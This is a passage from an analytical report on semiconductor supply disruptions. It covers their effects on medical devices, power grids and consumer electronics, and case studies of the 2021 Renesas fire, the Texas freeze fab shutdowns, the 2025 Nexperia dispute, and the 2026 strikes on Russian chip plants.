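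ResMed was short of the cellular chip that its standard apnoea machine uses to send each night's data to the patient's doctor. The machine can treat apnoea without the chip, and in 2022 ResMed began selling a version that stores the data on a memory card instead, according to HME News' *ResMed*. Most of the new machines reached the market in June, a year after the recall, and MedTech Dive reported that ResMed could then supply more customers than in recent quarters.

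ResMed was able to remove the part, whereas Elliott and Jackson's model assumes that a product always needs the same inputs. Even this simple change took months. A pump maker that lacked the chip controlling the motor could not have removed it.

The Philips recall and the chip shortage made each other worse, so it is hard to say how much of the waiting each caused. The shortage limited how many of the recalled machines ResMed could replace, even though ResMed's device sales in the Americas were 30% higher in the first quarter of 2022 than a year before. After a chip supplier failed to deliver what it had promised, ResMed cut its forecast of extra revenue from the recall by $100 million, or about 30%.

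Patients felt the combined effect. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *New law supports US semiconductor manufacturing* described many Americans waiting months for a replacement. ResMed sent machines to the sickest patients first, according to HomeCare. Roy found in interviews and conversations with sleep specialists that some clinicians did the same, while people with milder apnoea waited. Others offered alternatives such as mouthpieces that hold the airway open.

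The simpler machines also created a problem for patients because they could not automatically send proof of use. Medicare, the US public insurer, expects patients to use a CPAP machine for at least four hours on most nights. HME News' *AAH to payers* (2022) reported that a trade group had drafted a letter asking insurers to relax such rules temporarily. Since insurers generally pay for a new machine only every five years, Roy expected some patients to keep the simpler model until 2028.

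### Evidence of harm to patients

No published study appears to measure deaths or injuries caused by the chip shortage. In late 2021 AdvaMed told the US Department of Commerce that device makers had so far avoided disruptions to patient care. This is fairly strong evidence for the first year, because AdvaMed was asking for help and had good reason to stress any harm. The situation had worsened by April 2022, when more than 75% of the manufacturers in Deloitte's second survey said that their customers had turned to other treatments for some patients. Those treatments may have worked just as well or considerably worse, but the survey did not measure the results.

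The sleep physicians warned that untreated apnoea raises the risk of heart attacks, strokes and car crashes. Some serious harm is therefore plausible, but nobody can estimate the number of victims without knowing how many people waited, for how long, and how many would have used the machine.

Other device shortages have harmed patients. *Medical Device Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and the Public Health Impact They Have*, an FDA statement (Tarver, 2025), describes children who had to stay on ventilators longer in 2022 because suitable tracheostomy tubes were unavailable. In 2023, a shortage of children's oxygenators, which add oxygen to the blood during heart surgery, forced hospitals to defer some operations. Tarver does not attribute these shortages to chips, but they show how a missing device can injure people without a dramatic event that attracts attention.

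Poor records make harm from medical device shortages difficult to find. US manufacturers have to report expected shortages only during a public health emergency or just before one. At other times, the FDA often learns of a shortage from doctors who have already run out. *Medical Device Shortage Landscape Analysis*, from ASPE, the US health department's research office, counts an average of five device shortages a year from 2010 to 2019 and more than 20 in the first half of 2020. Some of that increase may come from better reporting. The increase also came before the chip shortage, so anyone comparing device shortages before and after 2020 would blame chips for problems that the pandemic had already caused.

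### Why device makers waited behind carmakers

*Global chip shortages* (van Houten, 2022), by the head of Philips at the time, put the medical industry's share of the chip supply at 1%. A chipmaker with a full order book gains little by serving such a small customer first. According to AdvaMed, device makers' suppliers delayed orders, cancelled them or sent fewer chips than they had promised. The delays ranged from two weeks to more than a year.

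Device makers were also badly prepared, since chips had always been cheap and plentiful. More than half of the companies in Deloitte's second survey had bought 75% of their chips from a single source, and 13% had kept no chips in stock before the pandemic. Nearly a third had since turned to independent brokers, who sell chips from other companies' stocks and sometimes from doubtful sources.

During the shortage, some chips cost 100 times as much as before. At that increase, a five-cent part would cost $5, which hardly matters in a machine that sells for thousands of dollars. Most device makers could have afforded much higher prices, but they struggled to find chips of the right type that they could trust.

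Requalifying chips also burdened device makers more than carmakers. ResMed's chief operating officer, Rob Douglas, said the company had to test how any new component would perform over its machine's life. Such tests cost about the same however many machines a company sells. In a hypothetical case where testing a new chip costs $500,000, a carmaker that builds a million cars pays 50 cents per car, while a device maker that sells 5,000 machines pays $100 per machine. Small manufacturers therefore tend to approve fewer alternatives in advance.

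Regulators can shorten the process somewhat. The FDA allowed limited changes to some approved devices when their usual components were unavailable, and later extended this policy indefinitely, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers still had to check whether a change made the device less safe. European device makers asked for similar freedom to use different chips, according to FDAnews' *MedTech Europe Calls for Immediate Actions Regarding Semiconductor Shortage*.

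### Attempts to give medical devices priority

AdvaMed argued that the medical device industry's small size made it easy to help. If device makers use 1% of the world's chips, giving them 20% more would take only 0.2% of the world's supply from everyone else. This argument is good for chips that many industries share, but weaker for specialised chips if device makers already buy a large share of them. Governments would also have to decide what to do when power companies and ambulance manufacturers made the same request.

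The Defense Production Act already allowed the US government to require companies to fill certain orders first. The FDA cannot issue such orders, but it advises the departments that can about which shortages would hurt patients most. The FDA's *506J Fact Sheet* describes how this worked in February 2021, when a winter storm stopped production of the plastic resins used in thousands of medical products. The FDA believes the government's response prevented shortages of syringes and blood collection tubes. The government later used the same law to obtain silicone for tracheostomy tubes.

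Device makers asked for similar help with chips. In March 2022 medical societies wrote to the health and commerce departments, according to CHEST's *Chip shortages threaten diminished supply of CPAP machines* (2022), and AdvaMed took executives from eight companies to meet the commerce secretary. ResMed's chief executive, Mick Farrell, said in an interview reposted in Awesome Capital's *ResMed CEO* (2022) that he had not expected the government to use the Defense Production Act, but that chip suppliers were beginning to respond to the company's appeals.

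Device makers describe mostly informal help, with officials bringing them together with chip suppliers. ResMed thought such talks could have immediate benefits. In its late 2022 reply to the sleep physicians, the health department also pointed to new subsidies for US chip production, but these could not help patients already waiting. The United States made only about 10% of the world's chips, according to AASM, so even a formal US order could not have directly controlled most fabs.

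The European Commission recommended in February 2022 that governments ask chipmakers to put critical sectors such as health care first. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023) later provided for a formal crisis stage, with priority orders and joint purchasing. In June 2026 the Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) proposed replacing that law and acknowledged "significant gaps" in the EU's ability to deal with a chip crisis. The Commission plans to finish a detailed crisis procedure by mid-2027.

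Priority rules can only redirect chips that are still being made, so they would help hospitals most if an attack cut only part of the supply of a widely used chip. If an attack destroyed the only production line for a pump's microcontroller, hospitals would depend on existing stocks until the manufacturer redesigned the pump.

### Power grids: late meters and working relays

Electricity companies waited longest for new equipment. The clearest example is smart meters, which measure customers' electricity use and send the readings to the utility by radio. Itron, a large US manufacturer, estimated in its *ITRI Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that missing components, mainly chips, had cut its revenue by about $100 million in one quarter, to $487 million. Without the shortage, revenue would have grown by about 8% instead of falling by 10%. A year later, Itron still lacked some analog and radio chips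 of the kinds carmakers also use, according to its *ITRI Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022).

Unfilled orders at Landis+Gyr, another large meter maker, reached a record $3.48 billion in the first half of 2022, according to Counterpoint Research's *Landis+Gyr Posts Robust H1 2022 Results Despite Supply Chain Constraints, FX Headwinds*. Customers therefore had to wait. Industrial News reported that more than 20,000 households had signed up for smart meters from SaskPower, a Canadian utility, when only 2,000 were in place. SaskPower later extended the programme to the end of the year.

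When smart meters are delayed, households still have electricity because their old meters keep working, but the utility has to wait for better data and more accurate bills. Distribution transformers were a worse supply problem for the grid than chips. These transformers, which lower the voltage for homes and consist mainly of steel and copper or aluminium, were the top concern in an American Public Power Association survey in August 2022. An earlier survey had found shortages of everything from smart meters to bolts.

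The companies and utilities described delays and lost sales, but none linked the chip shortage to a power cut. Their accounts are not a systematic study of outages, however, and a missing spare part could have prolonged a failure somewhere.

A chip shortage is more dangerous when people also lose equipment they already rely on, as sleep apnea patients did in the Philips recall. A storm, flood or attack could also destroy a power grid's relays and control computers. The utility would then need new electronics to restore service, and a long wait for chips could prolong the power cut.

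### How long a utility's spare parts might last

When a utility can't buy new relays, it can replace failed ones only from its stock of spares. The time until an average utility runs out is

years of cover = spares as a share of installed units ÷ share of units that fail each year

Suppose a utility has 10,000 relays and similar control devices and keeps 100 spares, or 1% of the total. If 0.5% of the devices fail each year, it uses 50 spares a year, so its stock lasts two years. The table shows how long the stock lasts under different assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

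| Share failing each year | Spares: 0.5% | Spares: 1% | Spares: 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 0.5% | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2% | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |

Under the middle assumptions, the utility's stock of relays would last two years, long enough to outlast a wait of a year or 18 months for new ones. If it also used 50 a year to build new substations, the stock would last only one year. The utility could avoid this by postponing construction, so the shortage would first affect new housing estates, factories and wind farms waiting for a connection.

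The average doesn't show that the utility could run out of spares for rare relay models long before it ran out of spares overall. Suppose the same utility has 200 relays of one type and two spares that fit. At an annual failure rate of 0.5%, it would expect one failure a year, and the third failure would leave it without a replacement. If failures are independent, the chance of at least three is about 8% within one year and 32% within two.

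A failed relay does not necessarily cut off customers, because important lines usually have backup protection and operators can often send power by another route. But each failure that the utility can't repair leaves the grid less protected against the next one.

The calculation also assumes that relays wear out one at a time. If an attack on the grid destroyed 150 relays in a day, the utility would use all 100 spares and still be 50 short. An attack on distant chip plants would therefore endanger electricity supplies much more if the same conflict also damaged substations.

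### Phones, consoles and network equipment

The scarce mature chips included display drivers, which control the pixels of a phone's screen, according to a chip researcher interviewed in *Impact of the global chip shortage on the development of in-memory chips*.

A hypothetical company plans to build a million phones, each with a $60 processor and a $2 display driver, and sell them for $600 each. If it receives only 90% of the drivers it needs, it cannot finish 100,000 phones. A shortage of $200,000 worth of drivers then holds up $60 million worth of phones and leaves $6 million worth of processors unused. The prices are invented, but their proportions show why making more leading-edge chips would not have solved the problem.

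Games consoles were also hard to produce. Shipments of Sony's PlayStation 5 fell 13.3% from a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2022), and fewer people owned one than had owned a PlayStation 4 at the same point after its release. The shortage also reduced sales of new games, which contain no chips, because fewer people had consoles to play them on. Technology executives mostly blamed the lack of chips, though transport problems and a shortage of workers contributed.

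A late phone or console is an inconvenience for most people, who can keep using their old one, but delays are more serious for someone whose only phone has broken or a household waiting for its first internet connection. The US Department of Commerce found that broadband equipment, like cars and medical devices, used the types of chips that were hardest to obtain. Existing connections could keep working, but network operators needed new equipment to reach more homes and spare parts for repairs.

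## Losing one supplier: the Renesas fire of 2021 and the Nexperia dispute of 2025

During the 2020–2022 shortage, nearly all chip suppliers fell behind at once, which makes it hard to judge the harm from losing any one of them. Two events show that harm more clearly. In March 2021 a fire stopped production in a Japanese building where Renesas makes car microcontrollers. In October 2025 a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments cut off many buyers of Nexperia's diodes and transistors, although its factories were undamaged.

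### The fire at Naka

The fire started before dawn on 19 March 2021, in a machine that coats wafers with copper at Renesas's plant in Naka, north-east of Tokyo. Firefighters put it out in under six hours, and nobody was injured. According to Renesas's *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021), the fire burned about 600 square metres, or 5%, of the first-floor clean room, where the plant processes wafers in filtered air because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The company first counted 11 burned machines, about 2% of those in the building.

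Production still stopped in the whole building because smoke had left soot in the clean room and the fire had damaged the pure water supply and the air conditioning. Losing 2% of the machines could also cut output by more than 2%, because a wafer has to go through every step in order. The fire damaged three of the building's seven copper-coating machines, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021). If all seven had been busy and every wafer needed copper, the remaining four could have handled at most 57% of normal output.

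Eleven days after the fire, Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) reported that closer inspection had raised the number of affected machines to 23. But about three-quarters of the unfinished chips in the building had survived. Chips take months to make, so this saved customers a good part of the wait.

Equipment makers, construction companies and other businesses sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help Renesas, according to its *UPDATE 5* (2021), and the Japanese government promised to help find new machines. Within a month the company had arranged for 17 of the 23 replacements to arrive in April. It could manage without four of the others for the time being, partly because the new machines worked faster than the old ones. The recovery at Naka is close to a best case, because if an attack damaged several plants at once, their owners would compete for the same engineers and machines.

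### Five months to full deliveries

Production restarted after 29 days, as promised, but at just under 10% of the old capacity. Renesas then missed its later targets.

| Milestone | Renesas's target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Production restarts | Within a month | 17 April, after 29 days |
| Production back to normal | End of May | 24 June, after 97 days |
| Deliveries back to normal | About 100 days after the fire | Still about 90% of normal on 29 July, after 132 days |

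The last replacement machine arrived on 27 May, and capacity stood at 88% at the end of that month, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021). Production returned to its pre-fire level in June, and Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) predicted normal deliveries by the third week of July. More trouble with the machines delayed this, and in Renesas' *Second Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021), the chief executive moved the date to mid-August, about five months after the fire. By then the building was producing roughly 30% more wafers than its regular capacity to make up for lost production.

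Deliveries recovered later than production because a restarted fab has no finished chips to send. The first chips to reach customers were those that had been unfinished at the time of the fire and survived it. Renesas expected to ship those from the first floor about 60 days after the fire and those from the second floor after about 90.

Renesas also tried to make the missing chips elsewhere. It judged that its other fabs or foundries could technically make about two-thirds of the building's products, but those plants were already busy. The fire cost the company ¥18.7 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2021, of which alternative production and similar measures recovered ¥6 billion. A chipmaker with no other fabs of its own would probably have recovered less.

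### What the fire did to carmakers

Renesas had about 30% of the world market for car microcontrollers, and two-thirds of the damaged line's output was for cars, according to Reuters' *Japanese carmakers assess impact of fire at Renesas chip plant*. The company expected its customers to receive fewer chips after about a month. Its chip inventories were already low, partly because an earthquake in February had stopped the plant for three days.

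Toyota was better prepared than most because it had agreements with some parts suppliers to stockpile chips, but both Toyota and Nissan planned production cuts. SemiMedia's *Toyota and Nissan plan to cut production due to Renesas fire* (2021) quotes Toyota executives who thought they probably had enough chips for June but were unsure about later months. They were reducing production before the chips ran out, to make them last.

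The best-known estimate of the total effect is a forecast by the Japanese bank Nomura that the world would build 1.6 million fewer vehicles from April to June 2021, about 7% of planned output. Kwon and Lee, in *[Car Semiconductor Shock] Global Car Production Volume Down 7% in Q2*, reported the figure on 31 March, less than two weeks after the fire. If the forecast was right, the fire accounts for about a sixth of the 9.5 million vehicles that the industry did not build that year because of the chip shortage.

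Missing Renesas chips can explain little of the increase in IHS Markit's estimate of disrupted production in the first quarter, which rose in late March from 1 million vehicles to nearly 1.3 million. Reuters' *Global auto recovery to take more hits from Japan chip plant fire* connects the increase with the fire and with a cold spell in the United States, but deliveries from Naka were not due to fall until April. The fire affected Japan's car output later. At the end of June, Daiwa Institute of Research's *May 2021 Industrial Production* (2021) still forecast that it would slow the industry's recovery until about July.

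### An earthquake and a power cut

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 closed the Naka plant for three months, according to Reuters. The 2021 fire, on part of one floor, did not stop the plant's other production line. The damaged building was running again within a month, but it took 97 days to return to full production, about as long as the plant had been closed in 2011.

Fabs can also stop for weeks when they lose electricity and natural gas. During the severe cold in Texas in February 2021, utilities cut off both to chipmakers in Austin to keep homes and essential services supplied (NXP, 2021). NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and industry, had to shut both its Austin fabs on 15 February, and Samsung's fab in the city also stopped. A government short of power after an attack on the grid would probably make the same choice, and chip production would then fall even if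 no fab had been targeted.

An NXP manager later described the shutdown and recovery. For planned maintenance, NXP takes about a week to shut a fab down safely and two more weeks to restart it, but this time the staff had only hours to shut down. Backup generators kept the stored chemicals and gases safe but could not run production. Water pipes burst in the cold, and workers had to cut holes in a roof so that a crane could lift out ruined parts of the air system. The staff then had to test just under 1,000 machines in each fab, because one stray particle can spoil a wafer. NXP says that even a split-second power interruption forces a fab to pause and recheck its equipment.

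Utilities were back by 27 February, and on 11 March NXP announced that it had resumed initial operations. By then it had lost about a month of wafer production because of twelve days without utilities. *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (Kim, 2021) reports that Samsung's fab was at 90% of normal production on 31 March, about six weeks after it stopped. Samsung said the stoppage had affected about 71,000 wafers.

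### What these stoppages cost the chipmakers

*Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (Kanungo, Mubarik and colleagues, 2023) puts the losses from the three 2021 stoppages at $286–357 million for Samsung, about $100 million for NXP and $171 million for Renesas. These figures need some correction.

The lower figure for Samsung should be $268 million, as in the cited newspaper article, which Slashdot's *Samsung Lost More than $268 Million During Power Shutdown in Texas* quotes. Samsung estimated its loss at 300 to 400 billion won, and $357 million is to $268 million as 400 is to 300, so two digits in the lower figure were evidently swapped. The table also dates the freeze to April instead of February.

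NXP's $100 million is correct as a forecast of the revenue the company would lose in the second quarter. The $171 million for Renesas does not match the article cited for it, Autovista24's *Semiconductor factory fire in Japan adds to global shortage* (2021), which gives ¥17 billion a month, or about $156 million. Renesas soon lowered that to ¥13 billion because the first estimate had included other production lines. The $171 million happens to be close to the ¥18.7 billion in sales that the company actually lost in the second quarter, before counting alternative production.

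Even with these corrections, the table does not show which stoppage was worst. Samsung's figure is the value of affected wafers, NXP's is the revenue it expected to lose, and the source for Renesas gives one month's losses. None of them includes the full cost of repairs. Renesas put the fire's effect on its second-quarter operating profit at ¥19.3 billion, more than its net loss of sales. It also expected to invest about ¥28 billion in replacing equipment and stabilising production.

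Chipmakers' losses also give little idea of the cost to everyone else. At the $25,000 per vehicle assumed earlier, Nomura's 1.6 million vehicles would have been worth $40 billion, over 200 times the chip sales that Renesas lost in the same quarter. Manufacturers may have built some of those vehicles later. Still, this is the kind of ratio that Elliott and Jackson's model predicts when a cheap part holds up an expensive product.

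### How Nexperia's customers lost their supply

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts. It produced about 100 billion of them in 2022 and had revenue of $2.1 billion, or about two cents per part. Its head office is in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, but since 2018 it has belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that is partly state-owned.

In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of how Nexperia was run. It used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that lets ministers secure essential goods in an emergency, and cited national and European economic security. Officials reportedly feared that the company's technology and production would move to China. The Dutch government denies press reports that the United States had pressed for the intervention.

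China responded by banning exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there. The ban was so effective because Nexperia had sent most of the wafers from its fabs in Hamburg and near Manchester to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. The European fabs could still make wafers, but carmakers cannot use chips until they are packaged. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

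Several European carmakers soon ran short of chips. An export ban can affect customers faster than a fire in a fab. After the Naka fire, chips that had already left the fab for testing and packaging kept customers supplied for about a month. The Chinese ban stopped finished parts from being exported, so buyers had only the parts that had already left China.

The Dutch government suspended its control of Nexperia on 19 November 2025. Some sales resumed, but European companies reportedly received only small amounts of chips. By then Nexperia had in effect split in two. The Dutch head office stopped including the main Chinese subsidiaries in its accounts from 1 October, because it no longer controlled them. The head office had wafers but had lost the Chinese plant that did most of its packaging, and that plant needed wafers.

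### The dispute in late 2026

A year later the two sides had not reunited, and each was replacing what it had lost. The Chinese business began looking for wafers elsewhere in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026, according to Yicai Global, it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain and resumed operations in Dongguan. The account relies on the head of the Chinese business, who has an interest in making the recovery look good, but it suggests that replacing the wafer supply took most of a year. The Dutch side agreed in September to have Tata Electronics make and package some of its chips in India.

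In July 2026 the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to create good conditions for the companies to resolve the dispute through talks (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). The companies have mostly gone to court instead. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures (China Daily, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). A Chinese court has frozen about $300 million of Nexperia's assets in China.

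In October 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, its founder Zhang Xuezheng and two of the Chinese subsidiaries for $2 billion, alleging that they disrupted its business by building a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and the sum (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A Dutch court has also granted Nexperia an injunction that protects its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). A return to the arrangement of early 2025 looks unlikely, because the longer each side invests in its own supply chain, the less it needs the old one.

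### Why two-cent parts were hard to replace

Other companies also make diodes and transistors, often in the same sizes and with similar ratings. But two diodes with the same rating may leak different amounts of current when hot or wear out at different rates, so the maker of a brake controller has to requalify the new part. Its engineers compare the specifications, build sample circuit boards and test them under heat, cold and vibration. The carmaker then has to approve the change. A typical endurance test keeps samples hot and under voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and extra staff can't shorten it.

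A company that uses 30 types of Nexperia part in 20 products could have to check up to 600 combinations of part and product, though one set of tests can often cover several. Moving the same chip to another packaging plant also requires checks, because the package affects how the chip sheds heat and whether its connections survive years of vibration.

Kanungo and colleagues describe a general weakness of chips that can each serve only one demand. If a customer's chip fails to arrive, that customer goes without even while other chips lie unused. In their model, making chips at more than one source avoids nearly half of a chipmaker's losses from uncertain supply. They modelled computer processors and measured profits, so the result doesn't carry over directly to diodes in cars, but the logic is similar. A second source helps only if the buyer has approved it before the first one fails.

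Nexperia's other packaging plants, in Malaysia and the Philippines, could not easily fill the gap. If Dongguan handled 70% of shipments, the other plants handled the remaining 30% and would have had to more than triple their output to replace it. Even a 20% increase, which would be hard for a busy factory, would have raised total shipments only from 30% to 36% of normal. Rival manufacturers had little spare capacity because investment in the technology for such basic parts had lagged for years, according to Nexperia's interim chief executive in Claims Journal.

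The low stocks are puzzling because two-cent parts are so cheap to stockpile. Suppose a carmaker builds a million cars a year, each with 500 Nexperia parts. The parts for one car cost $10, so a three-month supply costs $2.5 million. If the cars sell for $25,000 each, a one-day stoppage delays about $68 million worth of cars.

Part of the explanation is that the company that would have to store the parts usually isn't the one that loses most without them. Renesas's customers were mostly parts makers. Volkswagen told Reuters in 2021 that it had no direct supply agreements with chipmakers, and Renault said the complexity of the supply chain made it hard to judge how the fire would affect the company. A parts maker that keeps three months of diodes pays for the storage, while most of the benefit goes to the carmaker. Toyota's agreements with its suppliers were a way around this problem.

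### What sets the length of a stoppage

Customers' factories stand idle only after they have used up the chips on the way to them and the chips in stock:

days idle = days until new chips arrive − days of chips on the way − days of stock

If the result is negative, the factory never stops. New chips can come from the damaged plant, once it has been repaired and has made a new batch, or from another supplier with free capacity and a part the customer has approved. Any stoppage lasts until the faster of these two routes delivers chips.

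The table applies this to a hypothetical brake controller factory with a 20-day supply of chips in stock and another 30-day supply on the way. Repairs to the fab take 90 days, and making a new batch takes another 90.

| Situation | New chips arrive | Factory idle |
|---|---|---|
| No other supplier | Day 180 | 130 days |
| No other supplier, but 100 days of stock | Day 180 | 50 days |
| Approved second supplier with free capacity | Day 90 | 40 days |
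| Second supplier with free capacity, but 120 days of requalification | Day 120 | 70 days |
| Approved second supplier, fully booked for a year | Day 180 | 130 days |

In the fourth case, the customer tests samples while the new supplier is already making the chips. This saves 90 days, but the customer may have to pay for a batch that fails the tests. In the last case, the approval is worthless because the damaged fab recovers before the second supplier has spare capacity. The situation in 2021 was close to this, because full order books limited how much production Renesas could move elsewhere. Stock is the only protection in the table that works in any market conditions, because each extra day of stock shortens the stoppage by a day.

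Real supply also comes back gradually. A factory that depended entirely on the burned building at Naka would have stopped receiving chips after about 30 days and started receiving them again after about 60, if Renesas kept to its plan. With five days of stock, the factory would have been idle for 25 days. With 40 days of stock, it could have kept running through the gap, but it would still have received fewer chips than usual until August.

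If an attack destroyed a fab completely, building a new one would take three to five years, and most customers' wait would depend entirely on other suppliers. Those customers could not avoid requalification, and thousands of companies might need it at the same time.

An export ban also makes the decision harder because it can end suddenly. Nexperia's plants needed no repairs, so supply could have resumed as soon as a political deal lifted the ban. A parts maker that started requalifying in October 2025 risked paying for months of tests that a deal would make unnecessary, while one that waited risked losing those months.

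## Missile strikes on Russian chip plants in 2026

In 2026 Ukraine attacked semiconductor plants in three Russian cities, and at least 12 people died. The Renesas fire and the Nexperia dispute had interrupted chip supplies without injuring anyone. Ukraine said it attacked the plants because they make electronics for the missiles Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. The plants produce older kinds of chips, so the attacks are direct evidence of how strikes on mature-node production affect workers and neighbours. Most of the information about the attacks comes from the Russian or Ukrainian government, or from groups that support one of them.

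| Date | Plant | Reported casualties | Reported damage | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Kremny EL, Bryansk | 7 dead, at least 42 injured | Production buildings; over 150 flats | Governor on casualties and flats; Ukraine's General Staff on the plant |
| 22 June | Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant | 5 dead, dozens injured | A factory building, 10 apartment buildings, 6 houses | Governor |
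| 7 July | Kremny EL, Bryansk | No figures | A hit of unknown extent | Ukraine's General Staff |
| 23 October | Proton, Oryol | No figures on the day | A hit of unknown extent | Open-source analysts; the governor confirmed an attack on a business |

### What the plants make

Kremny EL makes integrated circuits, diodes and transistors, according to The Odessa Journal. Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk*, a Ukrainian investigation, reports that the company had 1,800 staff in 2025 and a catalogue of 1,200 components. Workers say they still use Soviet-era machinery. The company also makes semiconductor wafers for other businesses, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Kremniy El plant in Bryansk stops work after drone attack*, so a stoppage could hold up other Russian manufacturers.

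The Voronezh plant makes discrete components, microchips and power modules, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Voronezh factory feeds the Pantsir, the Iskander-K, and the Kh-101*. The website of VZPP-Mikron, cited in The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026), describes the plant as one of Russia's largest silicon foundries and an exporter. Meduza's *Five killed in Ukraine’s strike on a Russian missile-parts plant in Voronezh* (2026) reports that analysts identified the target as the main building of the "Sborka" ("Assembly") plant. The missiles may therefore have hit either a wafer fab or a building where workers package finished chips.

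Proton makes optoelectronic parts. Civilian versions of such parts are common in power supplies and factory controls.

Ukraine's General Staff calls Kremny EL a critical link in producing precision weapons, while the pro-Kremlin outlet Mash described it as a maker of chips for mobile devices, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian missiles strike “critically important” Kremniy El microelectronics plant*. Both descriptions could be true, since the same type of diode can go into a missile or a washing machine, but the evidence for military use is much more detailed. Frontliner notes that Kremny EL's director, Oleg Dantsev, has said it is the only supplier of components for many military products. The reports give no breakdown of sales, so the civilian share of its output is unknown.

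### Deaths and damage in Bryansk

The first missile hit Kremny EL at about 5 p.m. on 10 March. Ukraine said it had used British-French Storm Shadow cruise missiles. Analysts from the Ukrainian group KiberBoroshno counted at least seven hits on the plant, five of them on one building, according to Meduza's *A Ukrainian attack on a Russian missile plant killed at least seven* (2026). Russia's Investigative Committee counted eight missiles in the whole city. Meduza's *What we know about Ukraine’s missile attack on a microchip plant* (2026) describes dashcam footage that appears to show two missiles landing outside the plant, one of them on a road. That footage is hard to reconcile with the two counts taken together.

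The regional governor, Alexander Bogomaz, reported seven deaths and 42 injuries, with 29 people in hospital. Frontliner gives a later official count of 47 injured and adds that only one of the dead worked at the plant. If that is correct, most of the dead were neighbours or passers-by. That would be surprising, because the strike came during a shift change, when two groups of workers were on site, and several missiles hit the same workshop.

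Residents have claimed that between 17 and 200 workers died. Nobody has confirmed these figures, and their wide range suggests rumour more than counting. The official toll of seven also deserves some caution, since the governor's first statement did not mention the factory. It is best read as the number of deaths that Russian officials have acknowledged.

Bogomaz reported more than 150 damaged flats and expected the total to reach about 200. At two or three people per flat, damage to 200 flats would affect 400 to 600 people. The attack also damaged a neighbouring college, more than 20 cars and 33 commercial properties, including a dental clinic. Reporters who visited the next day saw a supermarket with its windows blown out and a damaged apartment building, according to AFP's *Death toll from Ukrainian attack on Russia’s Bryansk rises to 7*. The city housed some of the affected families in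 a hotel.

Russia accused Ukraine of deliberately targeting civilians, according to GDN Online's *Russia accuses Ukraine, Britain of terrorist attack on border city*. Open-source analysts matched videos of several blasts to the plant, which supports Ukraine's account that it was aiming there. Whatever the intended target, the attack affected people living nearby. Meduza traced footage of damaged homes and burning cars to about 150 metres from the plant.

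Earlier drone attacks on the same plant killed far fewer people. Six drones hit it on the night of 24 January 2025 without injuring anyone. Another night attack, on 28 April 2025, killed one civilian in Bryansk, according to the governor, and residents saw a large fire near the plant. The missiles of March 2026 carried much larger warheads than most drones and hit during a shift change, when the streets were busy.

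### Voronezh and Oryol

The strike on Voronezh also happened in the daytime. Governor Alexander Gusev reported five deaths and said that several dozen people had sought medical help, most of whom went home after treatment. Debris damaged the fronts and windows of 10 apartment buildings and the roofs of six houses. Gusev acknowledged severe damage to an industrial building but did not name the company. Reuters verified a video showing black smoke rising from at least two places in the factory (*Ukraine says it struck Russian missile electronics plant*, 2026), so there is little doubt that the missiles hit it.

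There is less evidence from Oryol. Residents heard at least four explosions on 23 October and then saw thick smoke, according to Meduza's *Missile attack on Russia’s Oryol region may have targeted Proton* (2026). Open-source analysts reported a hit on Proton, according to Murdoch's *Russian plant supplying components for Iskander missiles reportedly struck* (2026). The Russian outlet ASTRA confirmed the hit, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service. The governor, Andrey Klychkov, said only that missiles had struck a "civilian facility", a business in the city's Sovetsky district.

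People may have been hurt even though there were no casualty figures on the day. In May 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked another semiconductor plant in the same region, at Bolkhov. Klychkov first reported no damage but later said the attack had damaged the plant and several residential buildings, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian semiconductor plant making missile, jet parts hit in Ukrainian attack*.

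### What difference a warning makes

Gusev said that most of the Voronezh plant's workers had reached a shelter and were unharmed, despite heavy damage to the building. He said the people who were hurt, both at the plant and in the street, had ignored the missile alert. He had declared the alert at 11:40 a.m., according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes semiconductor plant in Russia* (2026). Residents began to report explosions at around noon, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's Voronezh under attack as key factory struck* (2026), so the workers had about 20 minutes to reach shelter.

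The first missile hit Bryansk about seven minutes after observers detected the missiles over the region. An air-raid alert was already in force, but residents complained that they had no shelters and that some neighbourhoods had no sirens. Others could not get into nearby apartment buildings because the electronic door locks were still on.

A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 580 metres in seven minutes and 1.7 km in 20. In practice the distance is shorter, because people first have to hear the alarm, believe it and leave the building. Seven minutes can be enough for workers to reach a shelter on the site, but not one across a city district.

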